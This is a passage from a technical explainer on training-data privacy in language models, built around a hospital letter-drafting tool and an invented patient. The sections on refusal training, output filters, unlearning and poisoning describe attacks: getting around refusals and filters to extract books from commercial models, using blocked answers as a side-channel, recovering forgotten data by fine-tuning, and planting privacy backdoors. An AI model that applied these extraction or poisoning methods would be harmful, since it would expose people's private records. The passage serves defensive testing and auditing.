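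The objection also concerns accuracy, because private fine-tuning can look more accurate than it is if the test material was already in the web data used for pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this by testing GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose public training data ends in 2020, on 355 Wikipedia articles newer than that data. For fine-tuning, they mixed these articles with 20,000 randomly sampled ones. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens. The table shows the share of claims that were correct in the articles each version generated.

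| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, most of which didn't exist when GPT-J was trained, private fine-tuning kept about a fifth of the improvement at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. It did better on science topics, probably many of which involved concepts already in the model's training data. The differences are small, and on AI topics the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic. The software's results also agreed only moderately with people's judgments. But human reviewers saw the same pattern. In the better articles on AI topics, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

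The private models wrote false statements in place of what they had failed to learn. The researchers think this happens because noise during training spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. The usual measure of training progress would not have revealed the problem, because the private models often predicted the articles' text better than the ordinary model did, even though they got more facts wrong.

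In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 30, the model learned only the facts that it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none. The training set was very small, which makes the noise far more harmful, so these thresholds wouldn't apply to a large one.

The hospital mostly wants its letter-drafting tool to have poor recall of the training notes, because the tool should take Halvorsen's diagnosis from the note in its prompt. But the tool may also fail to learn medical facts that occur in only a few notes, such as the dose of a new drug, and could then make one up. The hospital can reduce this risk by supplying such facts in the prompt and by checking a sample of letters against the notes, since a low average loss does not show that the letters are accurate.

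### Accuracy for small groups

A method that hides individuals can also hide small groups. Near and Darais warn that some private techniques can create or magnify bias.

In the hospital example, noise could obscure more of what the model learns from a small group of notes than from a large one. Over five passes, or 500 updates with batches of 1,000, a single note is used about five times and can push the model by at most 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 in total. The noise in any one direction adds up to about 0.001 × √500, or 0.022, which is enough to hide the note's effect. Twenty notes about a rare disease can together push the model by up to 0.1, about 4.5 times the noise. Two thousand notes about high blood pressure can push it by up to 10, about 450 times the noise. These upper limits assume that all the notes push in exactly the same direction, so the real effect will be smaller.

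Clipping adds to the imbalance. The model predicts unusual notes badly, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them the most. With a clipping threshold of 1, a gradient with a norm of 5 is reduced by 80%, while one with a norm of 0.5 is unchanged.

Defenders of private training can reply that ordinary training exposes rare cases most, so the patients who lose accuracy are often those who gain the most protection. They can add that training on more patients and in larger batches reduces the accuracy loss, because it lowers the noise for everyone. Showing the model the rare notes more often is a worse remedy, because each extra use increases the same patients' privacy loss.

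If the unit of privacy is a note, the software treats twenty patients with one note each exactly like one patient with twenty notes. A setting that lets the model learn about the rare disease from the twenty patients would then also let it learn about the one patient. If the unit is a patient, the twenty patients together can still have twenty times as much influence on the model as any one of them, so it can learn what they have in common while each patient stays hidden.

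An average score doesn't show whether a tool has become worse for a particular group. In the Munich study of discharge summaries, differential privacy hardly lowered the task score, but even that small drop could hide complete failure on a disease that affects 2% of patients. Before choosing ε, the hospital should compare the private and ordinary versions of the tool separately for each ward, language and rare condition, using enough held-out letters from each group to detect a difference. If the private version fails for one group, doctors can write that group's letters themselves until the hospital has notes from more such patients.

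## Testing whether refusals, output filters and unlearning hold

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its letter-drafting model without differential privacy, and a week before release an extraction test recovers Ines Halvorsen's diagnosis. Instead of retraining the model, the hospital could teach it to refuse requests for patients' details, filter its outputs, or try to make it unlearn her note. Any of these could let the model pass the same test before release. But passing would be weak evidence that her note is protected, because each remedy can hide a memorized note from ordinary requests while someone more persistent could still extract it.

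### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on requests it should decline, paired with polite refusals, or by rewarding it during training for declining. This changes the model's parameters so that a refusal becomes the most likely start of an answer to such requests. The training does not identify or remove memorized text.

Suppose the model originally completed Halvorsen's sentence with a probability of 0.9. After refusal training, it declines 999 of every 1,000 requests, but when it doesn't decline, it completes the sentence with the same probability as before. Each request then has a 0.0009 probability of revealing the diagnosis. A tester who sends 100 requests has a 91% chance of seeing no leak, while an attacker who sends 3,300 has a 95% chance of getting the diagnosis at least once.

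Nasr, Carlini and colleagues provided the classic evidence on a deployed product in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which studied gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model at the time. They counted output as training text if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. With ordinary-looking prompts, 0.02% of the model's tokens belonged to such passages, a lower rate than for any of the older models they tested. An adversarial prompt they found raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorized ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

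The researchers also gave the model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it. It produced the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sister model with no conversational training. A standard prefix test of the chat model would therefore have missed almost all of these passages, even though the model had already produced them.

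The attack worked on that one model, and OpenAI had 90 days to respond before the researchers published it, so the figures are historical. The gap between 3.5% and 75% still shows why anyone who trains a model to refuse should also test the version from before that training. A hospital that buys a finished tool should ask the supplier for those results. Even without refusals, prefix tests miss some passages that can be extracted. In a sample of training passages for GPT-Neo 6B, an older open model, Nasr and colleagues extracted 2,417 using unrelated prompts. The prefix test had missed 618 of them.

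To test whether a refusal holds, the tester should repeat each request many times, varying its wording, its language, the sampling settings and the part of the note it starts from. Someone who didn't build the safeguard should also have a few days to adapt their attacks to it, since developers who have seen a fixed list of attacks can block those and leave others open. Partial answers count as leaks, and so do refusals such as "I can't discuss Ms Halvorsen's hepatitis", which reveals her diagnosis.

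### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether newer products were better at preventing extraction. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied only a short opening from each book and used the same programming interfaces as customers.

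Their measure is stricter than a count of matching phrases. Software aligned the output with the real book, joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book. Passages produced out of order may not count, so the score can understate what the model reproduced.

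For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results. The cost covers the main stage of each run.

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so Ahmed and colleagues had to overcome the refusals first. They also found settings that avoided the companies' output filters. They tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety, as they caution.

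GPT-4.1's 4.0% shows how much a score can depend on the tester's effort. The model always stopped by the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one, so a tester who counts a single refusal as a pass may just have been lucky.

Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States. Most of the other runs, across all four models, recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The attempt failed at the first stage with every model, which suggests that the models weren't just guessing the text of the other books. The researchers told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked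 on some of the systems three months later.

### What a famous book implies for a private note

Text leaks only if the model has memorized it and the safeguards fail to block it. The book results are strong evidence about the safeguards, but much weaker evidence about whether a model has memorized a given private record, because a famous book is copied and quoted many times on the web.

Less famous books were much harder to extract. The attempt to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that has long been part of a common training collection, failed at the first stage with all four models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel known to be in the training data of Meta's Llama. The model wrote plausible prose of its own instead of the book's text. A web page about Halvorsen that appeared once in pre-training is probably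 closer to these books than to *Harry Potter* in how easily it can be extracted.

Her discharge note is at greater risk because it is in the fine-tuning file. If the model memorizes it, the hospital has no reason to expect refusals and filters to protect it better than they protected *Harry Potter*. They may protect it less well, because a company can block a well-known book but can't list every private fact on the web when it doesn't know which ones are private. Cost wouldn't deter anyone either, since a 300-word note would cost about 47 cents at the per-word cost of extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude. An outsider would have more trouble finding a suitable opening and recognizing the true note without a published copy to check it against.

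The newest commercial models in these studies date from 2025. No comparable public test seems to exist for the leading models released in 2026, although the companies may have run their own. The percentages therefore can't be applied to current products, which could do better or worse. A hospital choosing a model now should ask for results on that exact version.

### Filtering the output

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It may block text that matches the training data, or text that looks like personal data, such as names and record numbers. The filter doesn't change the model, so anyone who obtains the model file or accesses the model without going through the filter gets unfiltered answers.

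A filter for exact matches is easy to evade, even by accident. Suppose it blocks any answer that shares 50 consecutive tokens with a training note. If the model writes out a 200-token note but changes every 50th token, the longest match is 49 tokens, and the filter lets the answer through with 98% of the note intact. A paraphrase such as "Ms Halvorsen's liver infection, the C type" has no long match. Lowering the limit to five tokens would still miss the paraphrase and would also block letters that contain harmless stock phrases.

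In the study of books, GPT-4.1 scored 0% for *A Game of Thrones*, but its output retold the opening scene with the same characters and many of the same events. Such a retelling may or may not infringe copyright, but a retelling of a patient's medical record would harm the patient as much as the original text.

Filters that look for personal data don't depend on exact wording, but they use the same kind of detector that cleans training files, so they miss the same things. They also block legitimate work, since a letter about Halvorsen has to contain her name. It would be better for the hospital's tool to allow only names and numbers that are in the doctor's prompt. That would block another patient's name in Halvorsen's letter. It wouldn't stop someone from typing her name and finding out what illness she has, because the answer need not contain any new name. To prevent that, the tool could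 accept only notes that come directly from the records system, after the system has checked that the doctor may open them.

#### What a blocked answer reveals

A filter that compares answers with the training notes must check those notes, so its decisions can reveal what they contain. If the tool will repeat a sentence that the user supplies, the user can see whether the filter blocks it. An attacker who suspects that a person has one of 30 illnesses could submit a sentence about each, and the one that the filter blocks is probably true. Storing the notes in scrambled form doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to see which sentences are blocked.

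Such a filter can also undo differential privacy's protection, because it uses the notes again after training. Even if the hospital trained with a very low ε, the filter could reveal whose notes were in the training data. The filter's list of notes is also another copy of the data to include in the inventory.

The hospital can measure this leak with a membership test. It asks the tool to copy 500 training notes and 500 notes that it withheld from training at random, then counts how many of each the filter blocks. If the filter blocked 480 training notes and five of the others, it would identify 96% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, far better than most attacks on models. Adding the withheld notes to the filter's list would hide which notes the hospital trained on, but a blocked note would still reveal that someone was a patient. A filter that treats real and invented patients alike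 doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to compare the answer with the prompt.

The remaining tests can use records of invented patients planted in the training file. The tester should check whether the filter catches these patients' details when the model repeats them word for word, changes a few words, summarizes them, translates them or spreads them over several answers. The tester should also report how many legitimate letters the filter blocks, because doctors who lose too many letters will look for a tool without a filter.

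### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is meant to change the model itself. Let M be the training procedure, D the full dataset, D′ the dataset without Halvorsen's note, and U the procedure that removes it. Unlearning is exact if

Pr[U(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible models. In words, the result has to be statistically indistinguishable from a model that never saw the note. Throwing the model away and training a new one on D′ achieves this by definition.

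Retraining to remove one person's data is not feasible for a company that spent months on pre-training. The hospital only has to repeat a few hours of fine-tuning on the original public model without her note, provided it kept that model, the file and the settings. A developer can also plan for removals by dividing the patients into ten groups, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Removing one patient then means retraining only one of the ten models, though each model has less data to learn from.

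Even exact unlearning of a patient's record leaves the same fact in other people's notes, such as her sister's. It may also expose similar patients, just as removing the riskiest photographs exposed others in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model in the hope of getting close to the retrained one. One common method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. If p₀ is the probability that the model gave the text at the start and p is the current probability, the loss is

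(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a setting. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at first, 0.19 when the probability has fallen to a tenth and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. There is less and less to gain from pushing further, which limits the damage to the model's other abilities. But the formula contains only the probability of this text after this prompt. A low loss is compatible with the model still producing the diagnosis in answer to a different question.

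Excessive unlearning can also leave a trace. If a model that never saw Halvorsen's note would give "hepatitis" a probability of 0.001 after her name, and the unlearned model gives it one in a billion, someone who compares many illnesses will notice the gap. The tester should therefore check whether her note's score is unusually low or unusually high compared with those of withheld notes. The best comparison is a model retrained without the note. A hospital that can afford to retrain its model could use the retrained one instead, so this check is most useful for trying out a method on a small model before relying on it for a large one.

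The evidence for approximate unlearning is mixed. In the Munich study of discharge summaries, it removed most of the extra names that fine-tuning had made recoverable. But *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which later fine-tuning reversed apparent forgetting, and audits that found traces of information in models that no longer gave it when asked. A model that passes every test at release may therefore fail after further training.

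### Fine-tuning that brings text back

Companies let customers fine-tune some commercial models, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a creative-writing task, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest passages from the three models exceeded 460 words. The paper's main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

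Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the studies of ChatGPT and of the four commercial models, disputes that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper objects that the figure counts every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts per passage, when the usual minimum is about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from them. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training, the kind of control that Cooper and colleagues use to set a threshold.

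One of the paper's comparisons supports the criticism. After fine-tuning on invented stories, GPT-4o covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* by this measure, although its longest match was only 18 words. Liu and colleagues checked the books against unrelated ones and found far fewer matches, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the coverage. But that check can't show how much came from the summaries.

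The long passages are stronger evidence of memorization. When the models had trained on one author and were tested on others, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% in matches of 50 or more. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the book in matches of 50 words or more, which a summary can't explain. Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized earlier. A risk assessment should therefore include the long passages but not the 85–90% figure. It should also consider that the attack was expensive, since Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

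#### Recovering addresses without the answers

*Sleeping Secrets*, from October 2026, is closer to the hospital's problem because it concerns facts about people. Li and colleagues trained six small models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus and chose 100 pairs as targets. They then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the target addresses when asked. This imitates ordinary forgetting during later training, not deliberate unlearning.

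The imagined attacker has the resulting model and knows that it once learned email addresses, but has none of the real pairs. The researchers had the model generate addresses, kept the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability, and briefly fine-tuned it on them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on 50 real pairs that were not among the targets. The table shows how many of the 100 target addresses each model then produced, averaged over three runs.

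| Model | Before | After training on its own guesses | After training on 50 real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 53.3 | no matched run |

Such gains could come from better guessing, because the researchers had derived the names from the addresses. To test this, they applied the same parameter changes to a GPT-2 Medium that had never seen the target pairs. It got 13 addresses right both before and after the changes, while the model that had seen the pairs went from 42 to 63. In another control, the model guessed addresses only for invented people who were not in the data. None of the guesses matched a target address, yet recovery still rose to 57.3. Earlier exposure to the pairs evidently affected how many addresses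 could be recovered, in a way that ordinary questions had not revealed.

The effect depended on a link between name and address. When Li and colleagues paired names with random 12-character addresses, a model that had once reproduced 95% of them reproduced 1% after the Wikipedia training, and the attack did not raise that figure. Halvorsen's diagnosis can't be worked out from her name either, so the attack might well fail on it. The results for OPT-1.3B suggest that an attacker with some genuine notes from the same hospital could do better, but the study's comparison with real pairs used predictable addresses.

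Deliberate unlearning resisted the attack better than forgetting did. After NPO at a moderate setting, GPT-2 Medium gave 71.0 of the addresses before the attack and 71.3 after it. At a stronger setting, it gave 32 both times. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one method on one small model. Resistance to recovery also shouldn't be the only test, because even at the stronger setting the model gave 32 addresses before the attack, compared with 13 for a model that had never been trained on them.

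The hospital can use the same design by fine-tuning one copy of its protected model on harmless letters and another on a few genuine notes from patients outside the test, then repeating the extraction and membership tests on both. It should put a model that never saw the tested notes through the same steps, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had recovered memorized notes or only made the model better at guessing. The test is less urgent if no outsider can fine-tune or download the model, but the hospital's own next update is also fine-tuning and could have the same effect.

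### After a confirmed leak

Before anyone changes the system, the hospital should save the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the exact version of the model. It should then check whether the model was the source. A diagnosis in a letter may have come from the doctor's prompt or from a search of stored notes, and in those cases changing the model would not help. Repeating the request with the search switched off, and on the original public model, will usually show whether the model was the source.

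While the staff investigate, the safest course is to switch the tool off and have doctors write their own letters. The hospital then has four choices, which it can combine:

| Choice | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops known requests and answers within hours | The note in the weights, paraphrases, and any route around the filter |
| Unlearn | Makes the note less likely to appear, without full retraining | Possibly recoverable traces, and damage to other answers |
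| Retrain | Removes the influence of the notes left out | Old copies of the model, and the same facts in other notes |
| Withdraw | Ends all access that the hospital controls | Copies that others have already downloaded |

For a fine-tuned model that only the hospital runs, retraining is usually the right choice, because it takes a few hours of computing and gives an exact result. Leaving out only Halvorsen's note would probably not be enough. If the model memorized one note, it has likely memorized others for the same reason, such as duplicates or too many training passes. The hospital should fix that cause before it retrains. A filter is then a useful second layer. The staff must also delete the old model and its backups, because otherwise somebody may restore it after a server failure.

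Unlearning makes more sense for a developer who can't afford to retrain, and even then mainly as a stopgap until the next full training run. If Halvorsen has asked the developer to erase her data, a stopgap may or may not satisfy her legal right. The developer should at least tell her which method it used and not describe a blocked answer as a deletion.

Adding a filter or retraining the model does not change copies of the weights that outsiders have already downloaded. The developer can withdraw the file, ask known users to delete it and warn the people whose records were exposed. But these steps cannot make an exposed diagnosis secret again, so developers need to pressure-test the model's protections before releasing the weights.

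## Checking how privacy and other kinds of robustness affect each other

A team that makes a model more robust in one way has to test its privacy and other kinds of robustness again. Suppose the hospital retrains a model so that small errors in its inputs no longer cause mistakes, or adds another hospital's records to the training file. Either change produces a new model, so the leakage results for the old one no longer apply.

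Improving input robustness, which means giving consistent answers when inputs are altered, can weaken training stability, which means that the trained model depends little on any one record. The reverse can also happen. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so it applies more directly to a model that reads X-rays than to one that drafts letters.

### Adversarial training and membership

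The usual way to make a classifier resist altered inputs is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, the software searches for the small change d that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the altered image. It tries to minimize

Σ max (over |d| ≤ r) of loss(x + d, y)

where r is the most that any pixel may change.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how this affects membership inference. They tested three kinds of adversarial training and three "verifiable" methods, which train on a computed worst case across all changes within r. The table shows how often their attacks guessed membership correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

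| Training data | Ordinary model | Most exposed hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (1,900 photographs of 38 people) | 55.9% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (60,000 pictures of clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) | 57.4% | 75.7% |

One explanation is that adversarial training forces the model to give the same answer when a training image is changed slightly, but does not force it to do so for other images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 96% of altered training photographs correctly, but only 47% of altered photographs it had never seen. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph and check whether the model stays confident, which helps reveal whether the photograph was in the training data. Allowing larger changes during training raised the attack's accuracy from 66.5% at the smallest setting to 75.7% at the largest.

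Song and colleagues also removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained the model. Its confidence in the removed images changed more with adversarial training than without it, so hardening the model against altered inputs had made its training less stable. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that the number of steps needed to find an alteration that fools a model is a reliable sign of whether an example was in the training data.

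On Fashion-MNIST, however, the verifiable methods did not increase leakage. Those models got only 75–90% of their own training images right, so they had learned less that could leak. Song and colleagues also tested an extra penalty that made the model treat altered and unaltered images more alike. On the Yale faces, it reduced the attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, still above the 55.9% for the ordinary model, and raised the model's accuracy on altered, unseen photographs from 77.6% to 88.5%. They left open whether the conflict between privacy and robustness is fundamental.

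These figures come from attacks that mostly used a single confidence threshold. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with the stronger LiRA attack. It confirmed that adversarial training can increase memorization and leakage, but the more robust adversarially trained models did not necessarily leak more than the less robust ones. A hospital therefore can't estimate leakage from how strongly its model was hardened, and has to run the membership test.

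### Reconstructing faces

In a model inversion attack on a face-recognition model, an attacker with full access to the model uses an image generator to search for a face that the model labels as a particular person. If the attack works, it reveals roughly what that person looks like, but not which photograph was in the training data.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that three defenses against inversion worked by making models easier to fool with altered images. They then trained a model to rely on patterns that people can't see and that small alterations disrupt. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became easier to fool with altered images. A robust model relies more on the visible features an attacker wants to recover, such as the shape of a face.

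Adversarially trained models at first seemed to leak much less than this pattern would predict from their robustness. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, trace much of the discrepancy to weak tests. When they changed the attack's loss function and multiplied its step size by ten, its success rate against one leading defense rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The results also depended on which program scored them. For one adversarially trained model, a standard recognition program identified 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained program identified 90.1% of the same images. Neither program definitively shows whether a person would recognize the faces.

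These findings don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because inversion and membership inference measure different leaks. Torp and colleagues trained a model to memorize photographs with randomly shuffled labels, and inversion still failed against it. Both inversion studies come from one laboratory and cover only face recognition models to which the attacker has full access. A hospital that releases such a model should run both kinds of test and let the tester adapt the attack to the defense.

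### Planted records that expose other people's

Someone who can add records to a training file can also make other people's records easier to detect. For example, a simple classifier might label a scan by a majority vote of the five most similar scans in its file. An attacker wants to know whether the file contains Ines Halvorsen's scan, correctly labeled "hepatitis". He adds four exact copies, two labeled "hepatitis" and two labeled "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labeled "healthy". He then has the classifier label her scan. If her scan is in the file, the five closest matches are her scan and the four exact copies, and "hepatitis" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth match, and "healthy" wins by three votes to two.

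Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) introduced this construction in *Truth Serum*, then tried a cruder version on neural networks. They added mislabeled copies of a target photograph to the training data and ran LiRA. With eight copies, the share of members LiRA identified rose from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The wrong labels make the correctly labeled original an exception, so its presence changes the model more. Correctly labeled copies would not have helped, because the model would have memorized the photograph whether or not the original was there.

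One photograph of a ship shows the effect. Without planted copies, the model's confidence in the right label was 99.99–100% when it had trained on the photograph and 99.98–100% when it hadn't. With 16 mislabeled copies planted, its confidence was 0.4–28.5% when it had also trained on the original photograph and 0–2.4% when it hadn't, so any confidence above 2.4% indicated that the original was in the training data.

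Ordinary records lost the most protection. For the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect, four planted copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. A note that looked safe in an audit of clean data may therefore be unsafe if an attacker can add to the file. Tramèr and colleagues also tested the attack on text. Planting 64 sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit canary from 9,018 to 230, which raises its exposure from 6.8 to 12.1.

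If two hospitals train a model together, one of them could supply half the data. In an experiment with that split, an attacker who identified half of the other party's records also wrongly flagged 24% of the records that weren't in the training data. Planting harmful records in the attacker's own half reduced that error rate to 3%. Encrypting the joint computation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can follow the protocol correctly and still supply harmful data.

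Limiting how much loss any one record can contribute to training gives partial protection. A moderate limit greatly weakened the attack with planted copies, but ordinary membership inference still worked. A very tight limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and planted copies could still triple the inference attack's success at low false-positive rates.

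#### Tampering with the starting model or the audit

Later work shows that the attacker may not need access to the training file. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "privacy backdoors", which an attacker builds into a pre-trained model before a hospital downloads it. For language models, the attacker first makes the model memorize the target records. During fine-tuning, the model partly forgets any targets that aren't in the hospital's file, so its loss on them rises, which reveals that they are absent. The tampering can also increase leakage of similar records that the attacker didn't target. The hospital should therefore record exactly which model file it downloaded and from whom, and repeat its membership audit whenever it changes the starting model.

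Tampering can also mislead the audit. In *What Really is a Member?* (2025), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues poisoned training data so that membership tests on language models did much worse than random guessing. They also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to such poisoning. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes how someone can alter the image under test so that a non-member looks like a member. A negative result is weak evidence that a supplier didn't train on the hospital's notes if the supplier chose the training data and knew the test was coming.

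### How differential privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, including a malicious one. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this implies for an attacker who adds, changes or deletes up to k records. Let C be a non-negative cost that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and let J be its average over the randomness of training. If D is the clean dataset, D̃ the poisoned one and δ is zero, then

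J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof changes one record at a time, as in the earlier calculation for a patient with several sequences, so k changes can reduce the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by a factor of at most e^(kε). The average cost is the sum of these probabilities over all levels, so it can't shrink by more than that factor either.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to recommend a dangerous dose of 400 mg, and clean training gives recommendations that are on average 300 mg away from that dose. The table shows how small the attacker could make this average distance by planting k notes, according to the bound.

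| Planted notes | ε = 0.1 per note | ε = 2 per note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 mg away | 41 mg away |
| 5 | 182 mg away | 0.01 mg away |
| 20 | 41 mg away | practically 0 |

The attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε records, rounded up, to reduce his cost by a factor of τ. To halve it, he needs at least seven records at ε = 0.1, but one might be enough at ε = 2. These are minimums, and an actual attack may need more records. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, private training resisted poisoning better than the bound suggests. The bound is weaker when δ is positive, because an attacker might then be able to reduce the cost to zero.

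Halvorsen's privacy guarantee doesn't weaken as the attacker adds records, because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ only by her note, including pairs that contain many planted notes. But actual leakage is often far below the guaranteed limit, and poisoning can raise it toward that limit. An audit on clean data can't rule this out, so the hospital should repeat the audit after adding mislabeled copies of some canaries to the file.

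### The median, the mean and private statistics

Statisticians studied estimates that withstand a few bad records long before anyone trained neural networks. Suppose nine patients stayed in the hospital for 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days. The mean is 4.8 days and the median is 5. If someone changes the 8 to 800, the mean rises to 92.8 days and the median stays at 5. An attacker who changes four of the nine records can't push the median above 8.

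The same insensitivity is useful for privacy. If a stay can last up to 1,000 days, one record can move the mean by about 111 days, so hiding one patient requires noise on that scale. In this file, one record can move the median by at most one day. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible file. If five patients had stayed for one day and four for 1,000, changing one record could move the median from 1 to 1,000. A day's worth of noise would not hide that change, and adjusting the noise to the file could reveal what the file contains.

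Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei offered a solution in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). Their method starts with a proposed small limit on how far one record can move the estimate. It then uses a noisy test to check whether the file is safely far from any file that would break the limit. If the file passes, the method releases the estimate with a little noise. If not, it gives no answer.

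*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gave a general way to build private estimators from robust ones. For the median, the method counts how many records someone would have to change to make each possible answer the true median. In the file of nine patients, the count is 0 for 5 days, 1 for 4 days, 2 for 6 days and 5 for 800 days. The software then draws an answer at random, with each additional change an answer requires multiplying its probability by e^(−ε/2). Changing one patient's record shifts every count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

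With nine patients, the hundreds of implausible answers would together be much more likely than the good ones. With 9,000 patients in the same proportions, any answer other than 5 would take at least about 500 changes, so at ε = 1 the software would practically always return 5.

A robust method isn't automatically private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that robust methods usually assume the good data follows some distribution, while privacy has to hold in the worst case. Privacy also requires every record to have little effect, not just outliers. Hopkins and colleagues proved their strongest results for problems such as estimating means and covariances, and these results may not carry over to language models.

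### Why private training doesn't stop altered inputs

A model can be differentially private and still be sensitive to small changes in its input. Differential privacy compares models trained on different data, while resistance to altered inputs concerns how one trained model answers slightly different questions. For example, a program that ignored its training data would have ε = 0, the best possible privacy guarantee. But if it diagnosed hepatitis whenever a note had an even number of characters, adding one space would reverse the diagnosis.

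In practice, DP-SGD often makes this weakness worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that models trained with it tend to be easier to fool than the same models trained without it. This may be because clipping and noise slow learning and leave less smooth boundaries between classes. A theoretical analysis of small networks in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also suggests that the noise can increase the loss on altered inputs.

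Adversarial training is difficult to combine with DP-SGD because each record then appears in several altered versions. This takes much more time and memory, and the privacy calculation has to account for every version. Another kind of defense applies the mathematics of differential privacy to the input, adding noise so that small alterations barely change the model's answer, but this doesn't protect the training data. Song and colleagues tested one such method and found that it made membership inference more successful.

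### Whether rare cases require memorization

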